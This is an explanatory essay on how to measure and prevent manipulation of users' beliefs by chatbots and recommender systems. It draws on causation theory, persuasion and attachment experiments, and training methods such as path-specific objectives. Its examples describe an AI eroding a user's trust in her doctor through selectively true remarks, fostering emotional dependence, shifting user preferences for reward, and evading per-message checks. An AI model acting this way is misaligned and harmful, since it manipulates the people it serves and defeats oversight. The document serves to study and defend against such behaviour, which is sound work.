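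Lewis discusses a related example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist is ready to control a man's brain if he is about to do anything other than what she wants. He does what she wants on his own, so she never acts. His behaviour would have been the same whatever his initial state of mind, yet he is responsible for it. On Lewis's reading, pre-emptive causation is enough for responsibility even without dependence.

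The same reasoning applies to a company whose chatbot misleads 100 people, 70 of whom someone else would have misled anyway. The company can't leave those 70 out of the count for that reason, so 100 is a better starting point than 30 for deciding whom it misled. The lower figure may still matter for compensation, since a user who would have made the same mistake anyway may be no worse off. Whether the company acted wrongly also depends on what it knew and intended.

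### Several assistants with the same slant

If one chatbot had not led a user to a belief, another might have. Suppose five popular assistants all describe a supplement as safer than the evidence suggests, and a user consults all of them. Any one of them would raise her credence that the supplement is safe from 0.3 to 0.7, and hearing the same claim again would add nothing. If a developer replaced one assistant with a version that didn't mention the supplement's safety, her credence would still be 0.7. Each assistant's counterfactual effect is therefore zero, even though the five together raise her credence by 0.4.

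Each company could run a sound trial of its own assistant and truthfully report that the assistant made no difference. A regulator who added up the five results would conclude that the slant was harmless. Someone would have to change all five assistants at once, or study people who used none of them, to detect the joint effect. Results of exactly zero are probably rare, because a claim is usually more convincing from five sources than from one. But separate trials could still miss most of the joint effect.

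The same problem can arise when nobody uses more than one assistant. Suppose each of the five assistants has 20 users. If one company withdrew its assistant, its users might switch to the others and pick up the same belief, so the same number of people would hold it. If the company instead corrected the assistant and its users stayed, 20 fewer people would hold the belief. A forecast for one assistant therefore has to specify whether the company will withdraw it or correct it. For a rule that binds every company, the relevant figure is the joint effect on all 100 users.

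Chockler and Halpern propose a way to assign responsibility when no single contribution is decisive. They count the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the contribution in question. Its degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of her supporters was decisive and has responsibility 1. If she wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. Anything that wasn't a cause has responsibility 0.

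If any one of five assistants would have convinced the user, the other four would have to change before the remaining one became decisive, so each assistant's responsibility is 1/5. If the user believed only what a majority of the five told her, just two of the others would have to change, and each assistant's responsibility would be 1/3. The five values in the second case add up to more than one, so these numbers are not shares of the effect, and a court couldn't use them directly to divide damages.

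The measure avoids the conclusion that when five assistants mislead someone, none of them is responsible. But it also reduces a cause's responsibility when an unused backup was available. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy responsibility 1/2 for the broken bottle and Billy 0. By the same reasoning, the chatbot in the late message example would get 1/2 because the user's brother was about to write to her. This is hard to accept as a measure of what the chatbot did, since the brother's message contributed nothing. The number combines the chatbot's contribution with how easily something else could have replaced it.

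Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known when she acted. Blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations she ought to have considered possible, weighted by their probabilities. If a developer thinks its assistant is equally likely to be the only one with the slant or to share it with four others, the developer's degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.6, whether or not the others actually share it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives that were available, so the degree of blame is only one part of a moral judgement.

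### Influence on a language model's answers

Researchers face the same choice of measure when they study how people and documents influence language models. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) examines whether models tell users when outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a search result, has changed their answers. It uses a dependence measure, under which a piece of information counts as influential if the model gives the answer it supports, but gives that answer in at most one of four further attempts without it. If at least three of those attempts still produce the answer, the information counts as non-influential.

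Zhou and colleagues count information as non-influential if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, but they warn that the model may still have used it internally. When they trained models to name the information their answers depended on, they examined 50 cases in which a model wrongly said that its answer depended on a piece of information. In 48 of them, the model would have given the same answer without it. Some of those 48 statements might have been true on the process account.

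The dependence measure suits Zhou and colleagues' purpose, however. When a user suggests an answer and the model agrees, she wants to know whether she has gained an independent opinion. She has if the model would have given the same answer without her suggestion, even if the suggestion played some part in producing it. They can also rerun the model without the suggestion, which no experimenter can do with a person.

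But their test removes one piece of information at a time, so it would have the same trouble with duplicates as the separate trials of the five assistants. When they gave a model several pieces at once, the pieces supported conflicting answers, so the problem didn't arise. If two documents had made the same false claim and either alone would have misled the model, removing one would not have changed the model's answer. A model that applied the criterion perfectly would then tell the user that it had relied on neither document.

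## Manipulation that works through intermediate steps

A chatbot can change what someone believes by changing something the belief depends on, without arguing for the belief itself. In the supplement example, the chatbot changed whom the user trusted, and the forum then changed what the user believed. Trust in other sources is one of at least five such intermediate steps.

A user mentions that her doctor spent only ten minutes with her. The chatbot replies that doctors in a hurry often miss things. The chatbot has made no claim about any treatment, but she now gives less weight to everything the doctor tells her, including his warning about a supplement.

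The chatbot can also affect what someone reads next. Suppose a user asks where she can learn about a bypass planned near her town. The chatbot lists five websites without comment, four of them run by opponents of the road. She reads three and decides that the bypass is a mistake.

Manipulation through an emotional bond works more slowly. A man who lives alone talks to a chatbot every evening, and it tells him that it looks forward to their talks. In the second month, it mentions in passing that fasting would suit him. He believes this without looking into it, as he might if a friend had said it.

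Sometimes the user's own later reasoning completes the change in belief. A manager tells a chatbot that money is missing from the office, and the chatbot asks whether her assistant has ever explained why he stays late. He hasn't. The chatbot doesn't mention him again, but she thinks about the question for days and concludes that he is a thief.

A chatbot can also influence a user's beliefs through other people. For example, a mother asks a chatbot to help her write to other parents about a new head teacher, and it drafts a message in an alarmed tone. The parents reply that they are worried too. She takes their agreement as independent confirmation that the head teacher is unsuitable, although her own message prompted it.

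None of these steps is manipulative in itself. Librarians choose what to recommend, and a good teacher may ask one question and leave a student to work out the rest.

The total effect includes all five steps if researchers measure the belief late enough. If they asked about the supplement right after the conversation, before anyone had read the forum, they would find no difference between users who heard the doubts and users who didn't. A week later they would find the difference of 0.16. The process account requires evidence for every step, and most of the steps leave no trace in the transcript. Measuring effects route by route reveals only the steps that researchers thought to measure.

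### Conversations in which every message is harmless

A check that examines one message at a time can miss such a chain. Suppose a user's trust in her doctor is 80 out of 100, and she will stop consulting him if it falls below 50. Over two weeks, the chatbot says that short appointments leave little time for questions, that medical guidelines change quickly, that many patients find it hard to disagree with a doctor, and that his explanation of her blood test was brief. All four remarks are true, and each lowers her trust by 8 points. After the fourth, her trust is 48, and she turns to the forum.

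Any one of these remarks alone would have left her trust at 72 and her belief about the supplement unchanged, so someone who tested them separately would correctly report that no single remark affects that belief. But if the chatbot had left out any one of the four, her trust would have stopped at 56 and she would have kept seeing her doctor. On the counterfactual account, her belief therefore depends on each of the four remarks.

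The fault here is in the selection, since a fair description of the doctor would have included something in his favour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. It also points out that a recommender system can't make a user addicted in a single step, but might do so over many.

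Reading the whole conversation would reveal the one-sided pattern. Some automated tests examine whole conversations by having a model talk with a simulated user over many turns. But even a complete transcript ends before the user opens the forum, and Gausen notes that influence accumulates over time and can grow with repeated exposure.

### A second opinion that cancels the doubt

Tracing every step can also mislead, because each step can depend on the one before it even when the final belief doesn't depend on the first step. Suppose a user's doctor has warned her about the supplement, and her credence that it is safe is 0.3. The chatbot casts doubt on the doctor, and she stops believing his warning. If nothing else happened, her credence would rise to 0.7. But the doubts also lead her to ask a pharmacist, who gives the same warning, and her credence ends up at 0.3 again.

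She would not have asked the pharmacist without the chatbot's remarks. Once she had stopped trusting her doctor, her credence would have ended at 0.7 even without the pharmacist. But if the chatbot had not raised doubts, her credence would have stayed at 0.3.

Counterfactual dependence isn't transitive, because it can hold at every link in a chain of events without holding from the first event to the last. Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive. In the standard example, from Hall, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but it seems absurd to say that the boulder caused him to survive.

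One argument that the chatbot influenced the user's final belief starts from Lewis's definition, which counts any chain of dependent events as causation. Lewis accepts what this implies about the boulder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people resist the conclusion because they confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this boulder did. The process account also counts the chatbot as an influence, and has better reason to do so than in the hiker's case. Ducking only prevented a collision, whereas the pharmacist gave the user reasons that now support her belief, and a connected chain of events leads from the chatbot's remarks to those reasons.

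On the simple counterfactual account, the answer is "no" because 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, reaches the same answer with a method that still handles backup causes. He proposes that one event causes another if an active route connects them. To test a route, we change the cause, hold the steps on all other routes at their actual values, and check whether the effect changes. In the cancelled-call case, the route from the chatbot's remarks to the belief is active once we hold fixed that the brother didn't phone.

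The user who asks the pharmacist has no such route. If we remove the chatbot's remarks but hold fixed that she spoke to the pharmacist, she ends at 0.3. If we remove the remarks and let everything else change as a result, she keeps trusting her doctor and again ends at 0.3.

This result depends on how much detail the diagram includes. Suppose we add a step for the doctor's warning losing its force, and hold that step fixed while removing the chatbot's remarks. The user then trusts her doctor and has no reason to see the pharmacist, yet ignores the warning, so she ends at 0.7. The route through the pharmacist now counts as active. Hitchcock can reject this diagram because he requires a model to leave out possibilities we consider too remote, and a patient who trusts her doctor but ignores him for no reason is a strange possibility. But people could reasonably disagree about what is too remote.

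Both answers describe something real, because the chatbot changed what the user's belief rests on without changing how strong it is. Zero is the right figure for a study of what people believe about the supplement, but the remarks did harm, since the user still distrusts her doctor. Not every user will find a pharmacist, either. If three quarters of those who lost trust found one and the rest read the forum, the average effect would fall from 0.16 to 0.04.

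Other chains fail for a simpler reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Douglas Ehring's example, in which Jones throws potassium salts into a fire. The salts turn the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby, but the salts didn't cause the ignition. Similarly, a chatbot might mention that a forum has an app, which leads a user to read the forum on her phone, and what she reads changes her mind. Cei Maslen's solution is to state the alternative at each link. The chatbot caused the user to read the forum on her phone rather than her laptop, but her belief changed because she read the forum rather than not reading it. Because these alternatives don't match, the two links don't establish that the chatbot changed her belief. An investigator can apply this test to each link of a suspected chain, though it doesn't help with the pharmacist or boulder examples.

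### Where a chain ends

If the user persuades her sister that the supplement is safe, and the sister persuades a colleague, has the chatbot influenced the colleague? Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, gives reasons to think that a cause of a cause is always a cause. One is that causal relations seem to combine along a chain. Another is that we may want a notion of causation that treats all of an event's causes equally. If a cause of a cause is always a cause, the chain of influence has no natural end.

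Remote effects often fade without any rule to exclude them. In the supplement example, the doubts create 40 extra believers among every 100 users. Suppose each user has one sister, and a user's belief raises by 0.4 the probability that her sister shares it. Then 16 more sisters in 100 believe it, and if each sister has one colleague who responds in the same way, so do about 6 more colleagues. When effects travel along a single chain of yes-or-no steps, the changes in probability multiply, so the overall effect soon becomes too small to measure.

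The number of extra believers grows at each step, however, if each person talks to several others. If everyone has three listeners, with no overlap, the 40 extra believers among the users would lead to 48 among their listeners and about 58 among the listeners' listeners. Distance from the users is therefore a poor reason to stop counting. Researchers should stop where they can no longer measure or reasonably estimate the effect, and should say so.

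Accidental chains are different. The chatbot's remarks might upset a user, who goes for a walk and meets a neighbour who praises the supplement. Her belief depends on the remarks, but the remarks didn't make such a meeting noticeably more likely. Another user might miss a similar neighbour because she went for a walk. In a large trial, these accidents roughly cancel in the average effect. Lewis's version of dependence for chance events also excludes them, since it requires that the belief would have been much less likely without the remarks.

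It is better to count the whole chain as influence, even when it includes the user's own free decisions, such as her decision to read the forum. Who is responsible for the result is a separate question. If free decisions ended chains, a chatbot that persuaded someone with excellent arguments would have no influence on what she did next. Most of the steps described above would also end the chain, since they involve a choice by the user or by someone she knows.

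People often mix questions of cause with questions of blame. They count the warning missing from the summary of the doctor's letter as a cause, but not the silence of a chatbot that was asked about a recipe. Some philosophers take such judgements to show that causes must depart from what is normal or expected. Others, including Lewis, would say that both omissions are causes but only the summary's is worth mentioning. The second view is more useful for measuring influence, because the size of an effect then doesn't depend on our views about blame. The user's decision matters when we assign blame. She made an informed choice to look elsewhere if the chatbot's criticism of her doctor was accurate, but she acted on the chatbot's error if the criticism was groundless.

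### What turns an indirect effect into manipulation

An indirect effect can be innocent, as when a chatbot teaches someone to check her sources and she later gives up a false belief. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems using four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss how researchers might establish each one, but don't combine them into a definition. A long chain of intermediate steps makes all four harder to establish.

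A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, and users who distrust their doctors come back more often. The chatbot then has an incentive to lower trust in doctors. If that distrust leads some users to believe that a supplement is safe, the belief is a by-product that the chatbot has no incentive to produce, so an investigator who started from the belief would find no incentive behind it. The incentive also depends on the period over which the company optimises, because only a system trained on results over many conversations gains from a user who returns next week. An incentive doesn't show that a system acts on it, and Carroll and colleagues add that a system could behave manipulatively by chance without one.

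Intent, in their sense, requires that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they don't claim that the system has a mind. They suggest building on a test by Kenton and colleagues for whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In the supplement case, a tester could train the chatbot with simulated users who leave the service when they lose trust in their doctors. If the chatbot stopped criticising doctors, that would be evidence that the criticism had been a means of keeping users. Each further step in the chain gives the tester another relationship to change. A definition from Henry Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors, is even harder to satisfy because the system must foresee the result and be able to observe when it occurs. A chatbot that never learns what the user read on the forum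 can't observe what she came to believe there.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded. When influence works through several steps, a user can be aware of one step but not the next. She may remember that the chatbot criticised her doctor without connecting this to what she now thinks of the supplement. Asking her whether the chatbot changed her view is unreliable, because people tend to agree when an interviewer suggests that a system changed them.

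People's own explanations may not reveal why they changed their minds. Costello and colleagues asked people why a chatbot had talked them out of a conspiracy theory. Most of those it had persuaded credited its facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. People would give these answers if the facts alone had persuaded them, but also if they had accepted the facts partly because they trusted the chatbot. The experiments did find somewhat larger effects among people who trusted AI more.

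Harm usually means that the person would have been better off without the system's action. This comparison is hard to make even for a single message, because researchers have to estimate how the person's beliefs would have changed anyway. When the influence works through several steps, they also have to estimate what the user would have read, whom she would have talked to, and what she would have concluded. The harm may appear only at the last step, for instance if the supplement reacts badly with a medicine she takes. Carroll and colleagues stress that deciding which changes are harmful also requires value judgements, which will be contentious for political beliefs.

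In practice, the best place to begin is with the system's incentive to manipulate. Of the signs of manipulation, this one depends least on tracing the intermediate steps, because a company can examine how it trained a system without knowing what any particular user went on to read. Removing the incentive can also prevent manipulation that nobody has yet defined.

### Evidence on attachment

The largest experiment on one of these steps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 3,534 British adults, of whom 2,028 signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

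The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama model. The researchers controlled how strongly it sought a relationship with the user through a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. By varying the vector's strength, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions used humour, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics. They also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

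The trial mainly measured attachment and well-being. The figures below compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100, among people who talked with the chatbot for the full month.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by and connected to the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
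| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest. The warm chatbots also became less engaging over time, and their lead over the cold ones fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased. A month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

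Of the beliefs the trial measured, Kirk and colleagues report only those about AI itself. Participants who discussed politics rated their support for a policy before and after each conversation, in which the chatbot argued for the policy. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The paper does not report whether warmth made the chatbot more persuasive in any of these tasks, and the researchers planned to publish the moral and charity results separately.

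The trial is therefore strong evidence for the first step, from a chatbot's behaviour to a user's attachment, but it doesn't show that attachment then changes the user's beliefs about anything else. Even the greater belief in AI consciousness may not have come from attachment, because a chatbot that expresses emotions and claims to have had experiences directly gives users apparent evidence that it is conscious. The steering also made the model more likely to flatter users and agree with them, which might affect their beliefs in another way.

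Evidence for the second link is weaker. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt closer to a fundraising chatbot gave more to its charity, about €1 more for each extra point of closeness. But generous people may feel closer to a chatbot that talks about a good cause, and donations don't directly measure beliefs.

### Designs that would detect a chain

An experimenter can look for a chain by measuring the steps as well as the final belief. If she asks only about final beliefs, she has to guess which ones to test. If she tested 40 unrelated beliefs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she would expect two false alarms even if the chatbot had no effect. Steps such as trust in doctors are fewer, and each can affect many beliefs. A fall in trust would show that something was wrong before anyone had thought to ask about the supplement. Asking people how much they trust their doctors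 might itself make them question that trust, so the experimenter should ask only a random half and check whether the others end up with different beliefs.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) shows why researchers should examine each link separately. The experiment varied how warm a chatbot was and how closely it tailored its answers to the user's situation, then measured users' emotional trust in the chatbot and their trust in its competence. Both kinds of trust predicted how people's confidence changed, though in opposite directions. But neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect on trust. Without this last result, readers might have concluded that warm chatbots persuade people by winning their trust.

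Researchers can also randomise each stage. In one experiment, they have a chatbot cast doubt on doctors for a random half of its users, then measure users' trust in doctors. In another, they randomly assign people to read the forum or ask a doctor, then measure those people's beliefs about the supplement. With the original figures, the doubts raise the probability of losing trust by 0.4 and the forum raises credence by 0.4, so multiplying the two gives the total effect of 0.16.

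Multiplying the two effects can give the wrong answer if the people whose trust the chatbot changes respond to the forum differently from other users. Suppose the forum raises credence by 0.6 among the 40 users in 100 who lose trust only because of the doubts, but by just 0.1 among the other 60. The average effect in the second experiment would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, and the product would be 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. The true effect is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, twice as large. Researchers should also run a trial of the whole chain. If its result differs from the product, then either people differ in this way or the diagram leaves out a route.

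Some experiments already separate the stages in part. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes an exploratory comparison of how persuasive an assistant was before it had any track record and after it had built up a helpful one. The assistant happened to be right in 63% of the early disagreements and 49% of the late ones, so the analysis adjusts for whether it was right. It can't as easily adjust for other changes between the first and last rounds, such as practice or boredom. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a helpful or an unhelpful assistant, then have both assistants argue the same case.

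Influence that passes through other people is harder to control in an experiment, because researchers can't assign participants new friends. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) instead adds a second AI agent to a chat about healthy eating, and this agent accepts the persuader's case partway through. Researchers can then vary whether a participant sees someone else agree, though an unfamiliar agent is unlikely to influence them as much as a friend or relative would.

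Finally, researchers need to ask people for their judgements again later, because a chatbot's influence can grow after the conversation ends. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot shifted their judgements by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations straight after the conversations and by about 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. The control chatbot produced no change. Participants didn't realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two equally likeable and convincing.

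We would expect this kind of growth if people kept thinking about the scenarios or discussed them with friends. But the sample was small, and we can't tell from a later rating alone whether they did either. Researchers could find out more by asking people during the two weeks whether they had thought or talked about the scenarios, and by asking a random half not to discuss them with anyone.

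## Training a system not to use a person's beliefs as a means

An experiment can show that a chatbot has influenced people's beliefs only after the chatbot is built. A developer might prefer to prevent the influence by changing how training rewards it. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts to increase its reward. If the reward depends on what users do, and their actions depend on their beliefs, the system can increase its reward by changing those beliefs.

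### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. It is "instrumental" because the changed belief earns the system nothing by itself and matters only for what it leads to. Let D be the system's decision, U its reward, and X a variable such as the user's opinion. X_d is the opinion she would have if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every decision rule that earns the highest possible average reward, some alternative d gives

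E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

On the left, the decision stays the same and only the user's opinion changes. For a system that already earns as much reward as it can, any difference is therefore the natural indirect effect through her opinion.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the reward. When there is such a path, whether the system has the incentive depends on the specific probabilities and rewards. In the recommender example, a path runs from the posts through the user's opinion to her clicks. The opinions she held before she saw any posts also affect her clicks, but the system can't change those, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

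The test separates beliefs the system has an incentive to change from beliefs it changes only as a by-product. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for return visits, and its advice about a supplement affects both what users believe about the supplement and how much they trust doctors. If only distrust of doctors brings users back, the diagram has a path from the advice to the reward through trust but none through beliefs about the supplement, so any change in those beliefs is a by-product. The test can't show how strong an incentive is, and its result depends on the diagram being accurate.

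### Rewarding clicks as if opinions had not changed

Everitt and colleagues propose a reward that a recommender can't increase by changing what a user enjoys. The developer trains a separate model of what the user likes and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks she actually makes. The recommender still gains by showing her things she would enjoy.

Suppose a website shows each visitor five links, one after another, and she leaves as soon as she ignores one. She clicks any cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks every panda post after that. The expected numbers of clicks are:

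- Five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
- Five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- Five panda posts, with her opinion of pandas frozen: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

A system rewarded for actual clicks will show pandas. It has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, because the panda posts earn 2.0 clicks but would earn only 0.66 if she had the opinion that cat posts would have given her. If the system is instead rewarded for clicks calculated with her opinion held fixed, it will show cats. The website then gets about one fewer click per visitor, which gives a company a commercial reason not to adopt the method.

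The prediction model has to represent the visitor as she was before she saw the posts. In ordinary browsing records from the panda sequence, visitors see 2.6 panda links on average and click 2.0 of them, or 77%. A model trained on those records would count the fondness that the posts created as if it had existed beforehand, and the recommender would go back to showing pandas. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how each post would do if offered alone. Using only each visitor's first link would give the correct click rate of 40%, but would discard more than half the data.

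A system can still change a visitor's opinions when its reward is calculated as if they were frozen. If she would click a first panda post with probability 0.6, five panda posts would earn about 1.38 clicks even with her opinion frozen, so the system would show them. She would then become just as fond of pandas as she would if the reward didn't freeze her opinion, even though the system had no incentive to change it.

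### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to systems that make a series of decisions. They divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs may well be delicate. A developer who wanted to reward a chatbot for giving users the right political views would first have to rank those views, which she may think unethical or may not trust herself to do. Sometimes the law is the obstacle, as with a trading system that could profit by moving a market price.

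Their solution is to train the system on a path-specific effect, which leaves out whatever reaches the reward through the delicate part. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z(a) the user's beliefs after action a. Then

- ordinary training maximises E[U(a, Z(a))]
- a path-specific objective maximises E[U(a, Z(ā))]

In the second line, the system gets credit for everything its action does, except that the user's beliefs develop as they would have after the default action. Experiments generally can't recover these effects over several steps, so developers have to compute them in a simulation or make further assumptions. They also have to choose how beliefs develop by default:

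| Baseline | Assumed development of the user's beliefs | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | As they would if a trusted default system made the decisions | Developers can simulate the users and the system together |
| State baseline | According to a rule for how such beliefs usually change | Developers know how the beliefs tend to change |
| Fixed state | They stay as they are now | Developers can record the beliefs and expect little change |

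The frozen-opinion reward uses a fixed state as its baseline. Developers can choose a different baseline, but it must not depend on the action they are evaluating, or the system will again have an incentive to use the person's beliefs as a means.

The choice between a fixed state and a state baseline can change what the system does. Suppose a friend is sending the visitor panda videos, and she will be a panda enthusiast by the third link whatever the website shows her. With a fixed state, the system ignores this change and still shows five cats. With a state baseline that predicts her new interest, it does best by showing two cats and then three pandas, for 0.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5 expected clicks.

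A more obvious approach is to penalise the system for changing the user's beliefs, using the counterfactual account as the measure. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* points out that such penalties, called impact measures, give the system a new reason to control the user, because it gains by keeping her close to the baseline. A chatbot whose accurate answer had changed her mind could reduce its penalty by talking her back into her old opinion. The post contrasts this active effort to avoid influence with path-specific objectives, under which the system doesn't try to influence her.

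Farquhar and colleagues used a small simulated world to demonstrate the difference between using a change and responding to it. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the short path takes the long one, because the short path appears to earn nothing.

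They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, the agent took the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to its actual circumstances. This is less reassuring with beliefs, because a chatbot trained this way would have no incentive to destroy a user's trust in her doctor, but could still take advantage if she had already lost it.

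In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked came back more often, and by assumption everyone became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations.

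Over 2,000 steps, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They lost little accuracy and had no noticeable effect on loyalty. The policy baseline worked slightly better than the other two. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random, and accurate recommendations increased the drift because they showed users the same topics more often.

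### Influence without an incentive

The drift under random recommendations can't have come from an incentive, because a random recommender has no goal. Everitt and colleagues' definition deliberately excludes side effects of this kind. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if beliefs are also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable belief to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in exactly the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

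The simulated preferences were unstable by design. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that real political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions. They add that this stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present views, also radicalises her. A recommender designed only to interest her would then radicalise her. They know of no general way to prove that a belief is stable, though a single example can show that one is unstable.

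Most persuasion experiments don't show whether opinions are stable when a system has no aim of changing them. When a chatbot instructed to persuade moves political opinion by 12 points, this shows that opinions are manipulable, but they could still be stable without such an attempt. People's belief in conspiracy theories barely changed after they chatted about an unrelated topic, which is weak evidence of stability. A better test would have a chatbot discuss the theory itself with no aim of changing anyone's mind.

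### When a protected belief has an unprotected partner

Farquhar and colleagues connect instability with an objection that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised in 2021. The objection concerns a mobile game that sells weapons to its players, in which the system chooses each new player's first opponent. If she loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon, she may blame the defeat on the weapon and buy one like it. To prevent this, the developers reward the system for the purchases she would make if her ranking of the weapons had not changed.

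This works at first. Suppose the system can choose her an opponent with a plain longsword or one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. She learns from either match that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword changes her ranking. Because the system's prediction keeps her ranking frozen, it predicts that she will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

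Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, again no better than the longsword. Players use a mace differently, so watching one teaches her how to fight with it. Her skills and her ranking now change together:

| Opponent's weapon | Skill she picks up | Her ranking | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword fighting | Equally good | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace fighting | Mace is better | Mace |
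| Mace, with her ranking frozen | Mace fighting | Equally good | Unknown |

The system has to predict the last row to calculate its reward, but its data never include a player in that position. Players might buy the mace because they rank it higher or because they have learned to use it, and the data fit both explanations equally well. In the first case, freezing the ranking removes the incentive. In the second, the system will predict a mace purchase in the last row too, so it will keep choosing opponents with maces, exactly as it would have without the safeguard.

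With enough data, the system might find a few players who learned to use the mace without changing their ranking, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system's treatment of all players would then depend on what these few did.

The same thing could happen with the chatbot rewarded for return visits. Suppose its developers protect users' trust in their doctors but not users' habit of reading health forums, and the two nearly always change together. The chatbot could attribute the extra visits to forum reading and keep casting doubt on doctors.

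Defenders of the method can reply that an instrumental control incentive describes only what a system gains by controlling a variable, and was never meant to rule out side effects. This reply is correct if mace skills cause the purchases. The system then influences purchases through skills, which the developers did not block, and the change in ranking is a side effect, so the question is again whether rankings are stable. But if the ranking causes the purchases and the system wrongly attributes them to skill, it is being rewarded for the manipulation that the developers tried to exclude.

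Developers could test for this mistake by separating the two variables. For example, they might give some players a lesson with the mace while assuring them that both weapons are equally strong, and see what they buy. They could protect players' skills as well as their rankings. But each further variable they protect leaves the system fewer ways to increase sales, and if they protected everything that influences a purchase, the system would sell no more than it would by choosing opponents at random.

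### Whose preferences should count

Even a perfectly estimated baseline can be the wrong one to use. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions would have developed if the system had done nothing. They then ask which version of the person a system should try to satisfy.

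In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first conspiracy post at −100, but once converted he would rate each further post at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them has a positive total from the third post onwards, so it converts him. A system that scores every post by his present preferences does not convert him.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the second system will keep showing him conspiracy posts. If he lost interest, it would do best by drawing him back in, because it is still optimizing for his recorded preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

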